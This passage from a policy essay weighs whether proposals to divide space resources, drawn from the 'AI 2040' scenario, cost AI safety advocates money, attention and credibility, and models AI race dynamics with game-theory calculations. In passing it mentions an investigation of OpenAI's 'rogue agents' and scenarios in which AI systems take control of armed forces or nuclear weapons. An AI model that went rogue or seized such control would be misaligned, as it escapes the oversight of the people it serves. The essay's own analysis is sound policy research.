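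The AI Futures Project, which published the scheme in *AI 2040*, had only about five full-time staff in 2025. If one of them spent two months on the Space Governance Plan, that would take a thirtieth of the team's working year. For a small organisation whose work governments read, this is a real but modest diversion of effort.

Other recruits would take no effort away from AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance of all kinds, including satellite traffic, debris and arms control. Few of them would otherwise be testing AI models. 80,000 Hours has also heard that many space lawyers are unusually open to new ideas. Persuading ten of them to study claims beyond the solar system would more than triple the number of people working on that subject.

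Whether even a specialist should work on this subject depends on what AI will be like. JordanStone argues that AI could speed up technology without solving the problems of government, because it might serve one company or country, several AIs might serve competing owners, or leaders might ignore good advice. Whoever already controlled the launch sites, asteroids and lunar poles would then keep an advantage. He thinks early work matters even more if AI develops slowly, because a space industry could become entrenched before the transition.

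A critic replied that if AI can make ownership of space permanent, it can also make dictatorships, class differences and every other inequality permanent. The critic argued that people can't repair all of these in the few years before AI arrives, so they should work on the AI that threatens to lock them in. This is a good argument for sending most people to work on AI, but a weaker one for having nobody study space. Rules about launches and asteroids will affect who has power when AI arrives, and people who study AI are unlikely to write them.

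JordanStone doubts that races to other star systems matter much. He also suspects that growth on Earth could give one party a decisive lead before anyone competes for the rest of the solar system, though he hasn't made up his mind. If he is right, the most useful work on space concerns the next few decades, and very little effort should go into detailed plans for distant galaxies.

### Money

Funding for AI safety has grown even faster than the number of people working on it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the main donors, gives these estimates.

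| Funder | 2025, in millions of dollars | Expected in 2026, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

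The totals are too high because Manifund counts money twice when one funder on the list gives it to another. Coefficient Giving's billion dollars for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. But even if the true total for AI safety were only one billion dollars, three space governance specialists who cost $200,000 a year each would use just $600,000, or about one dollar in every 1,700.

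Philanthropists may soon have much more money to give. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and only part of the money would go to AI safety. TNW points out that a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink these budgets. A grant for studying galaxies that seems harmless when money is plentiful could then compete for funding with an investigation of dangerous AI.

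For now, grantmakers are scarcer than money. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide specialise in AI safety grantmaking, and they already pass up promising projects because they don't have time to assess them. If a grantmaker handles $40 million a year, a week spent judging a space proposal delays about $800,000 of other grants. That delay could easily harm AI safety more than losing the grant money itself. Space researchers could take up less of these grantmakers' time by applying to donors who don't fund AI safety, or by asking for one grant that lasts several years.

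### Public concern

Critics made a similar charge against AI safety itself, fearing that stories about extinction would distract people from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes and examines this line.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To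 keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if they came from *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings relative to the control group. The last column gives the adjusted P value; researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if this is below 0.05.

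| What participants rated | Month (2024) | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
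| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June survey. In every group in June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

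*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the result and concludes that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That assumption is reasonable for claims about public worry. Learning about one danger from AI can make others seem more believable, and the February survey found this effect.

Hoes and Gilardi's study provides much less evidence about whether work on a division takes effort away from preventing catastrophe. Their participants read nothing about dividing galaxies. They could also give every danger the highest rating, because rating one highly didn't require them to rate another lower. A researcher with 40 hours a week can't spend the same hour on property rights in other galaxies and on testing an AI model. Ratings collected just after someone reads five headlines also can't show where that person will give money or seek work over the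 next ten years.

Given these experiments, a newspaper article about who should own the stars probably won't make readers stop worrying about AI. But it could persuade a talented student to study space law instead of AI safety, and a survey of public concern wouldn't detect that loss.

### Officials' attention and political capital

Officials' time is scarcer than researchers' time, and donors can't easily buy more of it. Berger says government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff. If one of the remaining experts has to write a briefing on dividing the cosmic endowment, the government may have nobody else to check a new model in the meantime.

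Much of the work on space would reach different people from the work on AI. The UN has a committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, with a slow-moving working group on resources. A lawyer who asks it to consider claims beyond the solar system takes no time from anyone who inspects AI. But only heads of government and a few close advisers could make a deal in which the United States and China promise each other half the endowment. The same people would have to agree on limits to AI development and on inspections of data centres. An adviser with one hour of their time should spend nearly all of it on AI limits and inspections, even if talking about galaxies does no harm to the adviser's credibility.

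Political capital, the goodwill and concessions a government can trade for what it wants, is also limited. 80,000 Hours suggests that questions about the very distant future might use little of it. No government can be confident that it will still exist when remote galaxies become valuable, so it loses little by supporting a rule that is good for everyone, and it can show goodwill by doing so. 80,000 Hours admits that governments may not behave this way in practice.

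Sharing asteroids and the Moon would be harder to negotiate, because companies and armed forces already want to use them. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens and companies own resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since written laws to attract such companies. If China wanted the United States to give up some of these rights, it might have to offer a concession on AI inspections in return, or accept weaker ones. Postponing claims to other stars should therefore interfere very little with AI diplomacy, but trying to share the solar system, where an early lead matters most, could seriously hinder it.

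## Does talk of dividing galaxies cost its advocates credibility?

An adviser could lose a lot of credibility just by raising the subject of dividing distant galaxies, even though a government may lose very little by giving up claims to them. Officials can't check most of what experts tell them, so they rely partly on whether an expert seems sensible. If an adviser asks a minister to limit AI development and also to plan the ownership of other galaxies, the minister may ignore both requests.

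Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded the research group Rethink Priorities, gave a well-known version of this argument in a 2014 essay, *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. He argued that people tolerate only so much strangeness from one person. Someone who urges friends to give away half their income, become vegan, have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed by arguing for only one. Wildeford also recommended asking for a more ordinary policy if it would do almost as much good, such as a better tax credit for low earners instead of a universal basic income. He admitted that the evidence for his argument wasn't very strong.

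### Why *AI 2040* moved the galaxies to an epilogue

*AI 2040* makes demanding proposals to officials even before it gets to space. The United States and China would inspect each other's data centres, AI companies would publish all their research, and new data centres would remain vulnerable to destruction in case the deal collapses. A reader in Washington would have come to the galaxies only after all of these proposals.

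Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but isn't listed as a co-author, writes on Astral Codex Ten that the team took the material on space out of the main text. He says they worried that policymakers would get "weirded out" by descriptions of the auctions that would allocate galaxies, though he stresses that his account gives only his own opinions. The team still published the material as an epilogue and a supplement. The AI Futures Project links to the supplement from a menu on the scenario's opening page, along with 16 other supporting documents, so readers can find it quickly.

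The team made smaller changes for similar reasons. Someone warned Alexander against calling the scheme's payments to citizens a universal basic income, so he calls them a "citizen's dividend". An early draft called the plan's pace of AI development the "Golden Path", but Alexander says the "more dignified team members" removed the reference. Leaving his name off the author list also let him discuss the plan freely with less risk of embarrassing the others.

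But the main scenario is still very strange. Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and around 2040 AI systems get the final say over nuclear weapons. The team seems to have risked sounding strange only where the plan required it. Readers can't judge the plan without knowing who controls the missiles in 2040, but they don't need to know who will own other galaxies to judge an agreement to inspect data centres.

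The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals would not hold up if their supporters tried to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposals succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and applies it to its own plan, even though the details give critics more to attack. Without the space material, a scenario that ended with superintelligence in 2040 would have left out what happened to the rest of the universe, a question that follows from the plan.

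Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also seems willing to look foolish. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, he defended recommending "what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably won't listen. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, he said the team's goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He expected its "clumsy framing" to annoy a lot of people, and hoped that savvier people would make the ideas more compelling. Both remarks were about the whole plan. But the team did some of this persuasive work itself when it moved the discussion of galaxies.

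Kokotajlo and Alexander also expect the audience to change. Kokotajlo predicts that an American president will one day panic about AI, and he hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report that draws on the *Washington Post*. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plausible plan is ready. If they are right, officials can dislike a proposal to divide galaxies today, as long as it is available later and hasn't discredited its advocates in the meantime.

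### How readers and the press responded

Journalists who covered *AI 2040* mostly found things other than dividing galaxies hard to believe. Axios, tportal and ITmedia all summarised the plan without mentioning space, even though ITmedia's Japanese article, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, followed the scenario past 2040, to the point where AI systems take over control of the armed forces. To ITmedia, the danger that uncontrolled superintelligence would conquer the world sounded like science fiction. Semafor compared the plan to a "fairy tale" because it requires world leaders to set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Even Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the written summary of Luisa Rodriguez's long interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, left space out.

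The authors would have wanted this, but it doesn't prove that moving the galaxies out of the main text made the difference. Journalists might have ignored them there too, since a deal with China is bigger news. The team never released a version with the auctions left in, so we can't compare the coverage. Press coverage is also a poor guide to what officials think, because an aide who finds galaxy auctions ridiculous and stops reading doesn't publish that reaction.

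One hostile review shows how the damage could happen. In *Superintelligence soon*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) cites an old legal doctrine that lets a jury disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness lied about one important fact. He suggests a similar rule for AI scenarios, under which readers can reasonably dismiss a whole scenario if a key premise is plainly absurd. He was objecting to the scenario's economics, but a reader who applied the same rule to the epilogue could reject the plan for inspecting data centres because they found the talk of dividing galaxies absurd.

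Pethokoukis's rule is a bad way to judge a policy whose parts don't depend on each other. A mistake about growth in the 2030s might undermine much of *AI 2040*, because growth pays for the dividend and shapes the rivalry with China, but the inspections would be just as useful if the plan were wrong about galaxies. Busy people may apply the rule anyway, because dismissing a long document is much faster than working out which parts depend on the mistake.

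Specialists paid far more attention to space. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, readers argued at length about selling galaxies and giving them to religious fundamentalists, and one praised the supplement for admitting that slavery and torture are hard to define. These readers could object to the space scheme without rejecting the rest. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, one of the sharpest critiques of the epilogue, still ranks the future in *AI 2040* between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the outcomes its writer expects.

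Ridicule can come from inside the field too. *On owning galaxies* mocks the worry that most people will end up in an underclass "owning mere continents or major planets", though it concedes that serious people hold the view. Publication also brought help. About seven weeks after *AI 2040* appeared, Forethought published its nightwatchman proposal, which develops an idea from the supplement.

Some readers doubted that a document like this could persuade politicians at all. In another online discussion, one thought that much of it was too "out there" for people who spend their days on ordinary politics. Another replied that politicians' staff read such scenarios, and that a famous scenario raises its authors' standing. Vice President JD Vance read the team's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, which ended in either human extinction or rule by a tiny group, and said that it worried him. A very strange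 story therefore seems to have won its authors access. But *AI 2027* was about a danger to people alive now, so its success is weak evidence that officials would listen to a plan for dividing galaxies.

### Can an epilogue keep an idea away from policymakers?

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* expresses the fear that officials will adopt the scheme, and accept a permanent underclass because a widely read scenario did. Others fear the opposite, that officials will ignore the scheme. The post concedes that moving the space material to the back reduces the problem, but points out that people can still read, link to and write about it.

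The two fears are unlikely to come true with the same reader. An official who never opens the epilogue can neither laugh at it nor conclude from it that an underclass is acceptable, and one who finds it ridiculous is unlikely to turn it into policy. With different readers, though, both could come true. A congressional aide might stop listening, while an investor or a sympathetic adviser quietly adopts the part that suits them.

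Busy people will often hear about the scheme second-hand, which makes both problems worse. Alexander reduced the scheme to a remark about auctions. He was explaining why the team moved the material, so he had no reason to go into detail, but he left out the claim each person would receive, the waiting period before sales and the universal rights. The auction is probably the oddest part of the scheme, and on its own it sounds like a sale to the highest bidder. A short, fair summary at the top of the supplement would help, because people who repeat an idea often copy the sentence that is easiest to find.

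How much credibility would be worth risking for a more prominent place? According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. Suppose the plan has a 10 per cent chance, and that putting galaxies in the main text would cut this by a twentieth, to 9.5 per cent. Suppose also that humanity's chance of survival is 85 per cent with the plan and 50 per cent without it. The overall chance of survival then falls by

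0.005 × (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.00175, or 0.175 percentage points.

If a surviving civilisation achieves 10 per cent of what it could, as in the earlier comparison of survival and quality, this loses 0.00175 × 0.1 = 0.000175 of the best possible future. The illustrative agreement in that comparison raised quality by 0.2 percentage points. Here the overall chance of survival is about 53.5 per cent, so the agreement is worth 0.535 × 0.002 = 0.00107. The prominent version would therefore have to raise the chance of such an agreement by

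0.000175 / 0.00107 = 0.16, or about 16 percentage points.

Even if prominence cut the plan's chance of success by only a hundredth, a chapter on galaxies would have to raise the chance of an agreement by about three percentage points to make up for it, which is unlikely. These numbers are guesses, and nobody has measured how prominence affects officials. Still, an epilogue looks like a good compromise. Forethought found the idea there, so the authors got useful criticism and further research without making galaxies prominent to every reader in Washington.

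### Do extreme allies make moderates look better or worse?

Some campaigners hope that an extreme proposal will make other proposals look moderate. A treaty on data centres might seem ordinary next to a plan for dividing 20 billion galaxies.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested a version of this idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about the animal rights movement and the other, which they preregistered, about the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one, and the researchers varied only the radical group. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics like violence or destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

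Radical tactics produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. People who want to divide the galaxies have a radical agenda, but writing essays is not a radical tactic. On this evidence, they shouldn't expect their essays to make other people's AI treaties look moderate. The radicals and moderates in the experiments were also separate groups, whereas in *AI 2040* the same six people propose both the treaty and dividing the galaxies. A reader who thinks dividing the galaxies is silly may therefore trust the authors less.

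Older research looks at extreme requests from one person. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, Cialdini, Vincent, Lewis and colleagues (1975) asked students to accompany a group of young offenders on a trip to the zoo. About 17 per cent agreed when this was the only request. Half agreed when they had first refused the same person's request to spend two hours a week counselling young offenders for at least two years. Wildeford mentions this "door-in-the-face" technique in his essay as one way of using a strange idea to get a more ordinary one accepted.

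The technique appears to work because the person asking makes a concession, and the other person feels they should make one too. In a second experiment, one person made the large request and somebody else made the small one. Only about 11 per cent of students agreed to the small request, against about 32 per cent of those who heard only the small request. Each group had only about 20 students, so the difference could be chance, but the experiment gave no sign that a stranger's extreme request had helped.

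*AI 2040* doesn't follow this pattern, because it makes its main request before it discusses the galaxies and never withdraws the galaxies as a concession. A lobbyist could use the technique deliberately by opening a meeting with a plan for the whole universe and then settling for a rule about asteroids. But students on a campus had no reason to doubt the competence of someone who wanted volunteers, while a minister who hears about galaxies in the first five minutes might decide that the lobbyist isn't worth more time.

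None of these participants was an official, and none read about space, but the results are enough to reject a confident claim that extreme ideas always help moderate ones, or always hurt them. The results also favour having specialists in one organisation write about galaxies while a different organisation talks to ministers about data centres. Each can then be honest about its own work, and an official can dismiss the first without dismissing the second.

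### Has "superintelligence" become a respectable word?

As MacAskill's *How to make the future better* suggested in August 2025, the parties who matter probably ignore rules for rapid expansion into space because they don't expect such expansion for decades. If he is right, presenting the proposal more tactfully won't solve the problem. An official who thinks nobody will reach another star for a thousand years has good reason not to spend time on who should own it. An adviser would first have to change the official's forecast about AI, and then the forecast about space.

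The first of these has become easier. When *AI 2040* came out in July 2026, one commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog warned that superintelligence sounds absurd to a typical presidential candidate. Less than three months later, the American government was using the term officially. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By 4 October, he had chosen someone to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

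The word may mean less to the people using it than it does to Kokotajlo. A government can worry about AI systems that break into computers without believing that they will soon take apart a planet. China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms concern companies' internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The summit reportedly produced a way to communicate about incidents and a plan for further talks. None of these terms guarantees anyone a share of the wealth, computing power or space resources that superintelligence might bring.

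The public has also had time to get used to the subject. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on such AI, so its results should be read with some caution. They suggest that a politician can now talk about superhuman AI without confusing voters, but they are poor evidence of how voters would react to a proposal to auction galaxies.

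This still changes what an adviser can say. In 2025, someone who wanted to discuss sharing the gains from superintelligence had to introduce superintelligence first, and lost some credibility by doing so. Now they can start from the government's own term and ask what the two countries will do if one of them develops it first. That leads to questions about sharing computing power and the solar system's energy, which matter long before anyone reaches another galaxy. According to tportal, Kokotajlo says that many of the predictions in *AI 2027* that sounded exaggerated in 2025 are now common in the technology industry. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the new official vocabulary supports his claim. Talking about space could similarly become less damaging to an adviser's credibility if AI and robots visibly start to speed up industry.

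### Clauses that don't mention galaxies

An adviser who wants to affect what happens in space doesn't have to wait for that. MacAskill suggests changes to ordinary space law that would make sense to an official who has never thought about superintelligence. This is close to Wildeford's advice to look for a normal policy that does nearly as much good.

One approach is to write rules for small activities that would still work for enormous ones. MacAskill points out that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, so somebody will have to clarify this for the companies that want to mine the Moon. Suppose a new safety rule let each mining machine keep everybody else one kilometre away. Each machine would close only about 3.1 square kilometres, but the Moon's surface is about 38 million square kilometres, so roughly 12 million machines could close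 all of it. If a company's robots built more robots and doubled their number every month, the company would go from one machine to 12 million in about two years.

A negotiator could prevent this by adding a limit on the total area that any one operator may close. The limit would not constrain today's companies, because none of them is near it, and the negotiator could defend it as ordinary competition policy. It would matter a great deal if machines ever multiplied that fast.

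Drafting matters elsewhere too. The Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", but MacAskill notes that the other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources. A committee that thinks mainly about the Moon could easily approve wording that gives away the asteroids. MacAskill's proposed clause on travel beyond the solar system could allow only missions that inspectors have verified as scientific, instead of requiring international agreement. A diplomat might see that as a harmless way to protect research.

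Kokotajlo's team takes a similar approach to AI when speaking to people who work in policy. Rodriguez and Cox list the incremental steps he recommends, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use, for example, 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers. An official could support any of these without accepting all of Plan A.

Modest clauses also carry risks. If a lobbyist presents a limit on lunar mining as ordinary competition policy, and a journalist then finds the lobbyist's essay on owning the universe, the lobbyist will look dishonest as well as odd. The lobbyist would be safer giving a reason that is true and sufficient on its own, and answering frankly if asked about the longer term. A clause that passes because nobody cares about it may also have no defenders once a company wants it removed. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined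 his suggestions in depth and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

Someone still has to understand what the clauses are for. MacAskill also wants experts in space law to hear the arguments for an intelligence explosion and for how easy it might be to settle space afterwards. A lawyer who hasn't heard them could easily accept a version of the mining rule with no upper limit, because no existing company could come close to reaching one. So while the minister who signs the rules may only need to hear about the Moon, the few people who draft and interpret them should hear the full argument, including the part about galaxies, in seminars and papers.

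## Does proposing shares start a race to secure them?

Critics of early advocacy worry that rivals who had never thought about space would learn how much they could win, and would hurry to build AI or pile up wealth before anyone settles the shares. A general or an investor who hears in a seminar that one country could end up with billions of galaxies may decide to get there first, though a lawyer who hears the same talk may start drafting limits on mining claims.

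Supporters expect proposing shares to discourage a race. People race partly because they dread losing, and a guaranteed share would make losing easier to bear. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect races to grab resources beyond Earth whether or not anyone advocates a division. The question is then whether proposing shares would speed up or slow down a contest that may happen anyway.

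### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

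Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Some teams might hate each other enough to prefer the disaster, but Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out.

A guaranteed share would work by lowering enmity, since a team that gets something from a rival's victory has less reason to prevent it. Take two equally skilled teams that both set safety at 0.9, so each has an even chance of winning. Suppose a team that cuts its safety to 0.7 raises its chance of winning to 0.7. If losing is worth nothing, its expected payoffs are

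careful: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

reckless: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

and it should cut. Now suppose that losing to a safe rival is worth 0.4. The rival still has a safety level of 0.9, so the payoffs become

careful: 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.63

reckless: 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.598

and caution pays. The break-even point is a losing payoff of about 0.22.

In practice the loser's share comes out of the winner's, which also discourages recklessness by leaving a reckless team less to win. If the two teams divide one fixed prize and value every part of it equally, guaranteeing the loser about 18 per cent is enough to make caution the better choice. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of their share, 5 per cent is enough.

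But all this assumes that the rival stays careful. The table gives one team's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

| Choices | If losing is worth nothing | If losing safely is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay careful | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| This team cuts, the rival stays careful | 0.49 | 0.598 |
| This team stays careful, the rival cuts | 0.27 | 0.466 |
| Both cut | 0.35 | 0.49 |

When losing is worth nothing, the teams face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners on safety whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if they had stayed careful. A losing payoff of 0.4 removes the dilemma but doesn't guarantee caution. A team should then be careful if it expects its rival to be careful (0.63 against 0.598), but should still cut corners if it expects a reckless rival (0.49 against 0.466). The share makes mutual caution stable, but the teams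 also have to trust each other enough to choose it. To make caution the better choice even against a reckless rival, they would have to guarantee the loser about 36 per cent of the prize, assuming the prize is fixed and they value it linearly.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes another objection to the prisoner's dilemma picture, arguing that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race. If each team copied the other, a team would be choosing only between the first and last rows of the table, and caution would be the better choice even if losing were worth nothing.

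Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but players who chose it accumulated a personal risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The paper concludes that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than from a taste for risk alone. It recommends reducing competitive pressure. However, the danger in this game fell on the reckless player, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the careful one. The experimenters also did not vary what the loser received.

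### Listeners who already know about the prize

The same model can represent the critics' fear. A leader who hears about galaxies for the first time learns that winning is worth more than they thought. Unless they also believe that losers will get a share, losing looks worse by comparison, and enmity rises.

Suppose a leader values winning the AI race at 10 and losing it safely at 5, because even the losers would live on a much richer Earth. The galaxies are worth another 30. An advocate proposes splitting them evenly between the two sides, but the leader gives the split only a one-in-three chance of holding and otherwise expects the winner to take them all.

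| What the leader believes | Value of winning | Value of losing safely | Losing as a share of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't thought about galaxies | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| The winner takes the galaxies | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| One-in-three chance of an even split | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| An even split is certain | 25 | 20 | 80% |

The proposal moves the leader to the third row. If they started in the second row, because they already expected the winner to take everything, losing now looks better and they have less reason to race. If they were a newcomer who started in the first row, losing now looks worse and they have more reason to race, unless the advocate can convince them that the split has at least a two-in-three chance of holding.

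So the effect depends on who is listening and how credible the promise is. MacAskill pointed out that governments don't seriously discuss rapid expansion into space, which suggests that many officials are in the first row. Some investors and technology executives have for years talked about owning galaxies, so they wouldn't first learn about the prize from an academic paper. The numbers also apply only if the leader believes the galaxies are reachable. A leader who doesn't may ignore both the prize and the share.

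Some participants in these debates doubt that there is anything dangerous to reveal. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said that discussing how fast machines could take apart Mercury was not "infohazardous", meaning that the information itself would do no harm. The reader thought the race that matters is for economic power in general, not for solar collectors. A government that wants the largest economy already has a reason to build self-replicating industry, even if it has never considered claiming galaxies.

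A share of resources also may not address what the rivals fear. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies understand the dangers of racing but race anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. Someone who thinks a rival would become a dictator won't feel much better about losing if the dictator lets them keep a few billion galaxies. For such people, limits on what the winner can do may reduce hostility more than a bigger share would.

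*How to make the future better* suggests that the United States could credibly commit to sharing the benefits of AGI and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that they feel less need to build AGI themselves. China might even let the United States build it first if this commitment ensured that the United States would not then dismantle the Communist Party's rule. The promise of sovereignty may matter more to Beijing than any share of resources beyond the solar system.

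### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team gains by changing its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, the gap between the highest and lowest possible skill. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. The price is a higher chance of disaster in the one case in n, for n teams, where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when

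s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e × n)

and teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving enmity takes safety to 1.

The paper's more surprising result concerns information. The table applies its formulas to two teams and shows the chance of disaster.

| Skill gap (μ) | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
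|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is always safest, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. In the last column, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, so a team with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions.

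The percentages depend on simple assumptions, such as every skill level being equally likely, so they aren't forecasts. The first column is also becoming less relevant. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. But companies can now compare test scores and try each other's released models.

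*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes how two powers could keep a deal by growing in proportion, with each retaliating if the other pulls ahead. This works only if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, but in the model such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. However, in the second row of the table, where enmity is moderate and precautions slow teams down a lot, two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only their own skill. Inspections should therefore do less harm between rivals who already have a reason to tolerate each other's victory.

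*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that secrecy is safer. It describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when their capabilities are hidden. A firm that can see its rival speeding up can speed up too, and the threat of this may hold both back. Armstrong's model leaves out this effect because its teams choose their safety once and cannot respond to each other.

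In Fudenberg and Koh's model, low risk leads to endless racing and high risk rules it out. If real firms behave similarly, convincing them that AI is dangerous could slow them down even if nobody offers the loser anything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates the contest between firms from their impatience and from the harm each firm's risks do to everyone else. Dividing the endowment could weaken the contest, but an impatient firm that ignored the harm to others would still go too fast.

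The more teams compete, the closer to equal the shares must be for them to choose total safety. In the case where nobody knows anyone's skill and μ is 1, two teams choose it as long as losing is worth at least half as much as winning. Five teams do so only if losing is worth at least 80 per cent as much, and ten only if it is worth at least 90 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had no chance of winning, but an agreement between the United States and China would not make a third competitor that did have a chance any less inclined to race.

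### When strength decides the shares

The shares discussed so far do not depend on what the parties do beforehand. If bargaining power sets the shares, they will depend on those actions, which can bring back the race that the shares were supposed to prevent.

Economists often describe such struggles with a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock, in which each party's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V, and two equal rivals spend x and y on becoming stronger, the first rival's net gain is

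V × x / (x + y) − x

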